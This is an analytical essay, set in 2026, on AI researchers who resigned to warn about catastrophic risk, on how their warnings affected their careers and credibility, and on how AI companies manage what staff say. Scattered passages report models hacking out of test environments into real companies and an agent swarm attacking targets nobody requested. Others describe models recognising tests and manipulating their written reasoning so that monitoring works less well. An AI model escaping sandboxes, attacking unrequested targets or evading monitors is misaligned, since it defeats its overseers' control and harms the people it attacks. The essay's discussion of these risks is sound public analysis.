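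Daniel Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. In one of its two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone. The scenario attracted far more readers than such forecasts usually do.

This is close to the work Kokotajlo did at OpenAI, except that he can publish what he likes. If he cared a lot about speaking freely, his new job may be better than the old one, even though a non-profit can't offer anything like OpenAI's equity. He could also afford the change more easily because he appears to have kept the equity he already earned.

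Kokotajlo's forecasts are still taken seriously. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel invited him to debate Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress. They estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20% and Kokotajlo put it above 50%, according to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Patel had expected a fight and was surprised by how much they agreed on.

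Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and if it doesn't arrive then, people will hold that against him and his organisation. Leike is less exposed to this risk, because a researcher who runs experiments at Anthropic can keep doing useful work whenever superintelligence arrives.

Of the three cases, Kokotajlo's is the best evidence that a warning can help the person who gives it. He became influential largely because of how he left, whereas Leike was already eminent and Aschenbrenner attracted investors with a prediction about technology. But someone whose refusal to sign attracted no publicity might have fared much worse.

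### Paul Christiano's return to OpenAI

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. He left too early to be included in the table. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In 2024 he joined the US government's new AI Safety Institute as its head of safety, even though people had called him a former "AI doomer" (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

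On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's resignation, OpenAI announced that Christiano was joining its board. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, he received a seat on the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) instead reported that he would be a director of both organisations. He kept his post as a government adviser and agreed to stay out of all matters there that concern OpenAI, as well as all evaluations of AI models.

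In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He thought the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he was joining the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly. He asked the public to judge every AI developer by results that outsiders could verify.

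He kept warning publicly after joining. In an interview that November, he said the risk of AI taking over within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also saw a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slowed down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He wanted AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal a superintelligence, and the companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

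*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) leads with Christiano's new estimate, which may not be much of a change. His earlier estimate of 4% was already "more like" 10% than 1% by ratio, since 4% is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. But two months after joining OpenAI's board, he did call for OpenAI and its competitors to stop some of their most valuable research. He gave the interview as a private citizen.

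The OpenAI Foundation described Christiano as an "independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate and said its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. So at least for this role, OpenAI presented his concern about catastrophe as a qualification. As one reader of his statement pointed out, an agreement with California's attorney general gives the committee he joined formal authority to require safety measures and halt the release of a model. Another reader objected that much of the danger comes from training models and using them internally, before any release.

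Some people who shared Christiano's fears thought less of him for accepting. One researcher resigned in protest from Constellation, a centre for AI safety research. The researcher argued that AI companies had captured much of the safety movement, and that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the researcher themself, to behave with less integrity. Others replied that it is useful for some thoughtful people to join powerful institutions and argue from inside, even if they must say less in public.

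One reader thought Christiano had toned down his statement because he was now a director, while another found it starker than his earlier writing. Both could be right, since his concern might have grown by more than he softened his language.

In response to readers' questions, he also disclosed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement in 2021, including the non-disparagement terms. He had not said so publicly in the five years since. He said he held no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and holds none now. One reader first took his silence as a sign that he might not speak up when necessary, but found his explanation reasonable.

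Christiano's appointment shows that OpenAI will give an oversight role to someone who says its work could kill most people. But he had left five years earlier without a public quarrel, and very few people have his combination of technical and government experience. Someone who attacked the company while resigning last year might not be offered a similar role.

### The leavers nobody followed

Hinton, Sutskever and Leike had done research that shaped the field before they gave any public warning. Reporters also follow well-known people more closely, so what those people did next is more likely to be confirmed.

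Most of the departures came in 2024, during a hiring boom, and the same warning could do more harm to a career when the industry is cutting jobs. Demand for safety researchers was especially strong because Anthropic was building large safety teams, governments were opening AI institutes, and donors were funding new non-profits. Someone who has spent years studying misalignment can also present a warning about it as part of their expertise. An engineer who builds data centres or a lawyer who negotiates chip contracts can't, because employers in those fields don't need someone who worries about extinction. Nearly everyone in the table worked on safety, policy or governance, so their experience is weak evidence of how other staff would fare.

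People who leave Anthropic may find it harder to get comparable work. In 2024 an unhappy OpenAI safety researcher could move to Anthropic, the usual destination, and remain close to the most advanced models. Sharma and Coxon were leaving Anthropic itself. Sharma said he hoped to study poetry and practise courageous speech, which sounds more like a change of direction than a failure to find work, but it took him out of the field for a time.

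The largest gap in the table is the people who left without a public statement. Kokotajlo told Fortune that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on long-term risks had left by August 2024. Fortune reported that their number had fallen from about 30 to about 16, which is roughly 14 departures. Only five people in the table had left OpenAI by then, so at least nine of the 14 are missing from it. Some may have been content with the company or wanted a different job. Others may have signed a non-disparagement agreement or feared what a future employer would think.

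Jacob Hilton, Ramana Kumar, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler also signed the "Right to Warn" letter as former employees, though none became as well known as Kokotajlo. At least two of them had left OpenAI more than a year before the letter, so signing it couldn't have affected their first search for a new job. People in that position can warn more safely than someone who has just resigned.

A survey could fill some of these gaps by following everyone who left a frontier company's safety, policy and engineering teams in a given year, whether or not they spoke up. It would need to record their seniority, any job offer they already had when they left, and their income before and afterwards. It should also cover failed applications, because outsiders may be unable to tell people who wanted to stay in AI but couldn't from those who chose to leave the field.

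## Does a warning raise or lower the speaker's credibility?

Giving up money to warn the public about AI is good evidence that a person is sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his warning reached more people than any earlier one of its kind. Critics soon attacked his motives, allies and inexperience, but the colleagues best placed to contradict him agreed with much of what he said.

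### Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. He joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on projects including GPT-4o, and moved to Anthropic in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September, after only four months at Anthropic.

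He wrote that those who develop AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", possibly by 2030. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his prediction that self-improving AI would soon lead to "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) reports his criticisms of both companies he had worked for. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no competitor to be as careful. He urged other researchers to consider demanding different conditions rather than staying quiet.

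Coxon was milder in an interview with Axios the next day. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. His account of Anthropic is hard to reconcile with his accusation that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he meant that joining the race was itself irresponsible.

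Anthropic employees must stay six months before any of their stock vests. Coxon left two months short of that, so he gave up all his Anthropic stock, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Based on figures collected by Gitau and colleagues, two more months would have secured him stock worth roughly $120,000 to $160,000 at its original price, if his grant was typical for an Anthropic engineer and vested evenly. The stock would have vested around the time Anthropic went public, which was on 19 November according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

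### What his colleagues confirmed

Hubinger and Marks both replied to Coxon on X. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, though he believed it was "trying its best". He confirmed what Coxon had said about people's fears but did not agree that the company was irresponsible.

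Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI, said he was speaking for himself, not the company. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within the next few years. He said they continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". As evidence of the danger, he cited models from more than one developer that had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies.

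Marks also claimed that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That could be because people worry more as they learn more, or because of who joined first. Anthropic's founders started the company partly out of worry about AI, and they presumably hired people who shared it. If later recruits came for more ordinary reasons, senior staff would be more concerned even if nobody had changed their mind.

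### What Coxon did next

Coxon quickly became a public figure, with a Wikipedia article within a day and interviews with Wired, Time and Axios. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, he said that AI development "doesn't look that different from" science fiction films such as *Terminator*. On 17 September he appeared on television in PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026), just after OpenAI announced six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models.

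Lichtenberg reports that politicians also responded within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with leading three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same legislation. Coxon probably deserves only part of the credit, because the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed people that summer.

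The New York City Council invited Coxon to testify on 5 October about a package of AI bills, and he confirmed he would. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) listed Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, as other likely witnesses. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all planned to send representatives, three of them only after the council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that it could subpoena them. Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, would appear at the same hearing as the head of the company's team that tests its models for dangerous abilities.

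Coxon told Wired that he might next write independent commentary in the style of *AI 2027*, or work for an auditor or regulator if AI did not get out of control first. He does not appear to have announced a new job by early December. Gizmodo wrote that he would have more choices than before he resigned, which seems right, though few of them would pay as well as Anthropic.

### Why giving up money makes a warning more believable

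Economists call a sacrifice of this kind a costly signal. Words alone require little sacrifice, so a person who doesn't believe a warning can make it as easily as one who does. A large sacrifice can distinguish the two, provided that only someone who believes the warning would find the sacrifice worthwhile.

Suppose that a warning brings any speaker a personal benefit *b*, such as fame or job offers, and costs *c* in lost pay and damaged relationships. A sincere speaker also values the chance that the warning will prevent a catastrophe, which is worth *v* to them. An insincere speaker will give the warning only if *b* is greater than *c*, while a sincere one will give it if *b + v* is greater than *c*. Only sincere people will therefore warn when:

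*b < c < b + v*

Coxon's *c* included the stock he lost and probably any chance of returning to either company. His *b* should be judged by the benefit he could reasonably have expected beforehand, even though overnight fame made the actual benefit large. Leike's resignation had drawn 6.1 million views, and Sharma's, from Anthropic seven months before Coxon's, had drawn about 1 million. Coxon had arranged for a newspaper to cover his departure, so he must have hoped for more attention than Sharma got, but he could hardly have counted on more than 100 million views.

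The equity he kept in OpenAI complicates this a little. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but he could still gain from a rise in OpenAI's. It seems unlikely that he was trying to cause one, since he called OpenAI reckless, said its staff took the danger less seriously than Anthropic's did, and encouraged researchers to resist the race that both companies were in.

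Hubinger, Marks and Benton gave up nothing by posting, but they risked annoying an employer that was about to sell shares. Unlike Coxon, who had no Anthropic stock, they presumably had a lot. Coxon and the other three are harder to dismiss when they give the same account of what people at Anthropic believe, although a cynic can say that Coxon no longer has inside access and that the others still have a financial interest.

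One of the New York bills would give whistleblowers a share of any fines the city recovered from AI companies. A reward like this would make warnings more common but less informative about the speaker's motives. Those motives matter little when officials can check the alleged violation themselves. The reward wouldn't apply to a warning like Coxon's, which alleged no violation.

The larger limitation is that a costly signal is evidence of sincerity, not accuracy. In 2011, Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transport worker, was clearly sincere when he spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that Judgment Day would arrive on 21 May. That is about as much as Coxon may have given up by leaving two months early.

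### Was it marketing?

Some people suspect that AI companies encourage talk of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, or because it leads to rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Coxon anticipated this and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

The accusation is weak in his case. He had no Anthropic shares to promote, and *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, an article on the marketing trade site ContentGrip, points out that giving up the equity made his motives harder to attack. The accusation is more plausible against Hubinger and Marks because they still work for Anthropic. But a company advertising a powerful product would surely want customers to think it could control the product, and Hubinger said there was no plan for controlling the product's most powerful successors.

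Coxon claimed that executives express fear in private. If so, their fear isn't marketing, because no customers hear it. Outsiders have to take his word for what those executives said, though Marks's account of senior staff is consistent with his claim.

The argument about regulation is harder to settle. Under a blog post about Coxon, one reader argued that the big AI companies want rules that would keep others from building complex models. Another replied that the cost of computing power already keeps most competitors out. A third answered that anyone with money can buy computer chips, but a legal department that understands AI safety rules is much harder to get. The third reader has a point, and a wish to keep competitors out could explain why some executives favour regulation. But a rule can help a large company and still be a sensible response to a real danger. That motive also doesn't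 explain why a researcher would resign two months before receiving any shares in the company that would benefit.

### Was it coordinated?

Coxon planned his announcement with the press. He gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, so its story and his account came out together. ContentGrip calls this a "hybrid launch".

A week later, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a broader accusation in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argued that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who already belonged to an organised movement, effective altruism, when he joined OpenAI, rather than a programmer who had become alarmed by his work. Effective altruists try to find the most effective ways to do good, and many of them work on existential risk. Goertzel thinks the movement's network helped Coxon choose his moment and manipulate the media. He accepts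 that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt and that his technical ability is real, noting that Coxon won a silver medal for the United Kingdom at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Planning a story with a newspaper is normal for people who want the public to hear them, including whistleblowers whose allegations later prove true. It would damage Coxon's credibility much more if someone had paid him to make claims he didn't believe, or had written them for him. Goertzel doesn't allege either, and his view that the fear is sincere counts against it.

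Goertzel's version changes what people can learn from the resignation. If Coxon had joined OpenAI thinking that AI was safe and left Anthropic thinking that it might kill everyone, something he saw inside would presumably have changed his mind. His worry when he left is less informative if he was already worried when he arrived. Still, three years at two frontier companies failed to reassure him. He told Axios that his breaking point was the combination of competitive pressure and models that were becoming harder to monitor. He said that models now routinely know when researchers are testing them and think about that fact.

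The accusation also makes the marketing theory less likely, because someone who feared AI before Anthropic hired him had a reason to warn about it apart from the company's marketing.

### Was he too junior?

Coxon was young, he had worked only briefly at the company he was leaving, and his job was to make models more capable rather than safer. How much this matters depends on which of his claims is in question.

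He was well placed to report what colleagues at two companies believed, and his seniority matters little for that claim now that three more experienced people at Anthropic have confirmed it. But four months is a short time in which to judge whether a company behaves responsibly, and he would not have seen most of what its leaders and safety teams do. He admitted that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, which makes him more credible but weakens his accusation.

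No one's seniority can settle whether AI will kill everyone. Hinton, who has a Nobel Prize, has warned that it might, and people still disagree with him. But the worry is common in the field. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question specified people losing control of advanced AI. These are guesses by people with no special training in forecasting, but they make it hard to dismiss Coxon as a young man with an eccentric belief.

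### Newport's objection

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, took Hubinger and Marks at their word and was furious with them. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that employees of an American company were publicly admitting to building what they saw as a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping.

Newport thinks the danger comes from a narrow type of AI agent. An agent is an ordinary program that prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, records the result and repeats. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. The ones that worry Newport have hacking tools, a language model without its usual safeguards and few limits on what they may do, and they run for days unsupervised. He says companies could stop building these with almost no loss of expected revenue. He suspects they continue because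 they hope to create a superintelligence that will either save the world or destroy it.

This gives the public something much more specific to demand than Coxon did. But Newport probably underestimates how much would be lost by stopping. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Those agents didn't need hacking tools, but long runs with little supervision are clearly valuable to AI companies. The result also makes it harder to share Newport's confidence that agents built on language models are too limited to become superintelligent.

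Newport's moral objection doesn't depend on that forecast. If Hubinger believes there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, why does he work for a company that builds it? Marks answers that the other companies would carry on anyway, perhaps less carefully. Hubinger can also say that he works on preventing the catastrophe. Someone can believe both men are sincere and still think much less of them for staying.

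Climate scientists face a similar problem when they fly to conferences. *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2016) found that people who read a climate researcher's advice on saving energy considered the researcher less credible, and were less inclined to follow the advice, if they learned that the researcher had a large carbon footprint. Coxon avoided the charge of hypocrisy by resigning, but he can no longer see what Anthropic is doing, and his knowledge of its models will soon be out of date.

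### Does asking for something make people trust an expert less?

Some critics complain that people who warn of extinction don't offer a remedy. Coxon, for example, asked colleagues to call for "different conditions" but didn't say in the post which ones. The complaint is a fair criticism of how useful the warning was, but a person can be right about a danger without knowing how to prevent it.

For *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher, Myers, Vraga and colleagues (2017) showed each of 1,235 American adults one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist. One statement only gave information, while others urged action or supported a particular policy. People found the scientist about equally credible in five of the six versions, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. His credibility fell only when he called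 for more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ between the versions.

The experiment could have missed small effects. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 206 people, and the smallest difference that the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting was:

*2.8 × √(2 ÷ 206) ≈ 0.28 standard deviations*

The result still suggests that people don't find an expert less credible just for advocating a policy, but may do so when they dislike the policy or are surprised by it. If so, Coxon's vague call for different conditions should have done little damage to his credibility. A demand to shut down the largest data centres might have damaged it more with some audiences, although many Americans would have welcomed that demand in September 2026.

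Vagueness can also make a warning less effective. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined the results of 127 papers on frightening messages, most of them about health. On average the messages changed attitudes, intentions or behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, and they worked better when they told people how to protect themselves. An ordinary reader of Coxon's post could do very little about superintelligence. Speakers may therefore have to choose between naming a remedy, which makes a warning more useful, and leaving it out, which offends fewer people.

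These experiments only loosely resemble a resignation from an AI company. The fictional climate scientist had no former employer to accuse and no shares to give up. Climate scientists also largely agree about what causes climate change, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether AI poses an existential risk.

A more recent study tested a different complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as bias. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed headlines to 10,800 people in three online experiments. Some headlines described AI as a catastrophic risk, and others described its present effects or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout the experiments, people worried more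 about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The study measured concern about AI rather than trust in the person giving the warning, and the effect of a headline is likely much weaker than that of weeks of news coverage. But it suggests that speakers like Coxon aren't distracting the public from AI's immediate harms.

### Reach is not evidence

Coxon's post had nearly 76 million views overnight and more than 115 million by the next day, about 19 times as many as Leike's post and 115 times as many as Sharma's. Coxon's larger audience does not show that he was better informed than Leike, who had run OpenAI's alignment research. Coxon told Wired that the difference was mostly due to timing, because AI models had recently been escaping from test environments.

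Lichtenberg suggests that the post may have started an availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People tend to find a claim more plausible when they can easily remember hearing it. Some of them then repeat it, which makes it more plausible to others. Both true and false claims can spread this way without new evidence, so the size of the audience is almost no indication of whether Coxon was right.

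Suppose one expert's testimony triples the odds that a claim is true. Three experts who reached the same conclusion separately would multiply the odds by 27. But if all three had accepted the same colleague's argument, together they would only triple the odds. Hubinger, Marks and Benton are somewhere in between. Each has worked on AI safety, but at the same company, where they have probably read and discussed the same results. Their agreement is excellent evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, but much weaker evidence that the belief is correct.

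### Standing with the public and among peers

View counts on X measure how often a post appeared on a screen, not whether people trusted its author. The many interviews and the invitation to testify show that journalists and politicians thought Coxon was worth hearing, but they would also invite someone whom their audience found alarming or just interesting. A poll would be more useful than view counts if it asked people how much they trusted Coxon compared with an executive or a university scientist who said the same thing.

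His standing among other AI researchers seems to depend mainly on what they already thought about AI risk. Safety researchers at Anthropic supported him, while Goertzel attributed his resignation to a network of doomers. Newport says many computer scientists with no formal connection to Silicon Valley share his doubts about superintelligence. A researcher who wants to stay in AI safety may therefore lose no credibility by giving a warning, but one who hopes to work with sceptics could lose a lot.

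*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals and found a similar division. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those least concerned were the least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety, such as instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek power and avoid being switched off. Learning about these ideas may make people worry, or people who aren't worried may not bother to learn about them. The sample was small, and people with an interest in the subject may have been more likely to answer.

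People will judge Coxon by his forecast, as they will Kokotajlo. If AI has caused no catastrophe by 2030, many will remember him as wrong. But if the real chance was 10%, he was right to warn them, even though there was a 90% chance that he would look foolish.

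## How do companies manage what staff and executives say about the danger?

No frontier AI company is known to forbid staff from saying that AI could kill everyone. The companies mostly control who speaks for them, which research results they publish, and when. Some executives now agree in public with much of what departing researchers say about the danger. The more serious accusation is therefore that companies conceal what they know about particular models, rather than how worried their leaders are.

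### Posting in a "personal capacity"

Companies commonly let only certain people speak on their behalf and forbid all staff from revealing confidential information. Google's published code of conduct bars employees from discussing the company with reporters without its communications department's authorisation. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published their social media rules, so outsiders have to infer them from what employees post without getting into trouble. California law forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, so a company there would take a legal risk by punishing an engineer for supporting a bill to pause AI.

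Employees often add that they are posting in a personal capacity, as Samuel Marks did when he backed Jacob Coxon's resignation post. Two members of OpenAI's safety staff did the same that week when they called for AI companies to slow down, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the technology blogger paddo (2026). The disclaimer makes clear that the company has not approved the statement. The company can point to it if a customer or regulator objects, but it doesn't protect the employee from dismissal.

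Readers often ignore employees' disclaimers. Newport accused Anthropic in a headline of threatening to kill billions of people, though he was responding to two employees' posts. Evan Hubinger made it less clear that he was speaking only for himself when he wrote that "we" have no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Stanciuc took this as a description of the work by the person responsible for it. That is reasonable, because what a team leader knows about the work is more than an opinion, even with a disclaimer attached.

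### Reviewing research before publication

Companies usually review a paper before their researchers can submit it. Reviewers look for trade secrets and for details that would help someone misuse a model, but they can also object to findings that embarrass the company. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made its reviews stricter and was delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months.

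Miles Brundage had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy and thought some limits were reasonable, but he gave the growing constraints on publishing as one reason for resigning in October 2024. Kokotajlo had made a similar complaint that summer. However, OpenAI did let its researchers publish the warning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

These reviews probably matter more than the rules about social media, since they determine which alarming test results become public. Outsiders see only the experiments that passed review, so they can't tell whether a company has few alarming results or publishes few of them.

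### Raising a concern inside the company

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, five months after the press exposed its exit agreement. Also in October 2024, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for developing dangerous models, to give staff a way to report breaches anonymously. California has required large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel since January 2026.

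In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven AI companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Gradings like this, and the institute's later scores for contract terms, measure what a company has promised in writing, so nobody could have learned from them how OpenAI would treat Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026.

Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) asks whether Coxon would have done more good by staying at Anthropic and raising his concerns there. An internal hotline is useful to someone who has discovered that the company skipped a safety test. But Coxon objected to the company's whole strategy of reaching superintelligence before less careful competitors do, so he would have been reporting his concerns to the people who chose that strategy.

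### Keeping quiet before a share offering

American securities law gives companies another reason to limit what people say. A company may not offer shares to the public before it files a registration statement, and after that its written offers must take the form of a prospectus. The SEC can treat publicity that stirs investors' interest as an offer, even if nobody mentions shares. If a company breaks these rules, the SEC can delay the sale and buyers may be able to demand their money back. When *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders just before the company sold shares in 2004, Google responded by adding the interview to its prospectus.

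Nolan reported that Anthropic filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) covered the public filing on 26 October. Dario Amodei, Hubinger and Marks all issued their warnings between those dates, when the company's lawyers would probably have preferred silence. Warnings that a product might kill everyone seem unlikely to attract investors, although people who consider such warnings marketing would disagree.

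The same body of law makes it risky for a company to hide its executives' fears. Investors can sue over a prospectus that omits a material risk, and executives who privately put the chance of catastrophe at 10% would struggle to explain why the prospectus didn't mention it.

### Three replies to a resignation

When Jan Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in May 2024, Sam Altman replied that "he's right we have a lot more to do". The next day Greg Brockman, the company's president, posted a longer answer that he and Altman had both signed. It listed OpenAI's work on safety and acknowledged that nobody had a proven method for reaching AGI. Although Altman had agreed with Leike, OpenAI broke up the team Leike had led.

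Anthropic said much less in February 2026 about Mrinank Sharma, whose resignation letter described constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". The company did not immediately respond when Fortune asked for comment. Around the same time, Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic was "under an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder, which supports part of Sharma's complaint. Amodei had earlier denied in a television interview that the company engaged in "safety theater".

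Anthropic first responded to Coxon with a prepared statement, telling CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to paddo. OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. Anthropic's statement is hard to disprove, but it doesn't answer Coxon, because even the strongest safeguards in the industry could be inadequate.

Within five days, however, Amodei had given interviews about the danger and published a long essay on it. The difference may be because Coxon's post reached far more people than Sharma's. But the Hugging Face break-in also happened between the two resignations, and Amodei says it helped change his mind.

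### Amodei's interview and essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must slow how quickly they make their models more capable, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," as quoted by paddo.

He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the break-in, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had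 happened to it.

His plan has three parts:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
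3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. They make a promise to slow down easier to check, but they don't slow anything down themselves.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so he thought researchers could learn little from them about controlling dangerous AI. He compared research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models have the faults that researchers need to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

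Coxon suggested in his thread that the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon also thought that a private company should not decide when to begin the last stage of the race to superintelligence. paddo concludes that the two men agree about the danger but that Amodei's remedy is the opposite of Coxon's. Calling the remedies opposites goes a little too far, since agreements between governments would take some decisions away from Anthropic. But those agreements don't exist yet, so Anthropic still decides its own pace.

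In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes Amodei's point that commercial incentives can create a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that applied equally to every company would help preserve Anthropic's lead. Amodei could be sincere and still find it easier to support a slowdown when his company is ahead.

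Amodei returned to the subject at the end of November, after Anthropic had gone public. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He also says that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential, and that he asserts without really arguing that things will turn out well if everyone does their job.

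### Pachocki's post

Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on its website. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki calls for "extreme caution" and worries that nobody is prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies have shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

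The timing of Pachocki's essay was odd. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the company had released its GPT-6 Astra model three days earlier. On the same day as the essay, OpenAI said in another post that its researchers now got 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own. Nolan reports that it had also begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

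Pachocki says in the essay that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because that is the only way to stay at the frontier, but he denies that a great acceleration is the right collective choice. He also says the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI.

Pachocki also discloses in the essay that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading its models' written reasoning is "progressively diminishing", which few outsiders could have established for themselves. Pachocki gives three causes: models now mix their reasoning with supervised communication, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning out.

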